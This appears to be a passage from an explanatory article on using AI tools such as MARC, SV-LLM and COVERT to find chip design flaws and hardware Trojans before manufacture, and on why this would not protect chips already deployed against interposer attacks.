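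AI could help defenders most by finding flaws before a chip is manufactured. A designer can correct a mistake in the design files, but after manufacture the vendor may have to slow the chip down to contain a flaw, or may be unable to fix it, as with the read-only code in AMD's Milan chips. Chip makers also have an advantage over attackers because they can give an AI system the complete design, which outsiders usually have to infer from measurements.

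Researchers have begun to build tools for this. Lyu and colleagues mention MARC, which searches a chip's design and documentation for vulnerabilities and tries to confirm them, and SV-LLM, which helps verify the security of a whole chip. COVERT writes test programs to detect hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip. It needs a reference design, so it would suit inspectors best where the design is open, as with OpenTitan.

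AI reviewers would not necessarily have prevented the interposer attacks, because Intel and AMD had deliberately given up freshness. A reviewer might have pointed out the risk again, but the companies would still have had to decide whether the protection was worth the lost speed and memory.

Checking designs before manufacture also doesn't protect chips already in use. If AI finds a flaw in a design in 2027, fixing it may protect customers who buy the finished chip a few years later. But attackers can immediately use AI to study servers that companies already own and may keep running long after the improved chip goes on sale.
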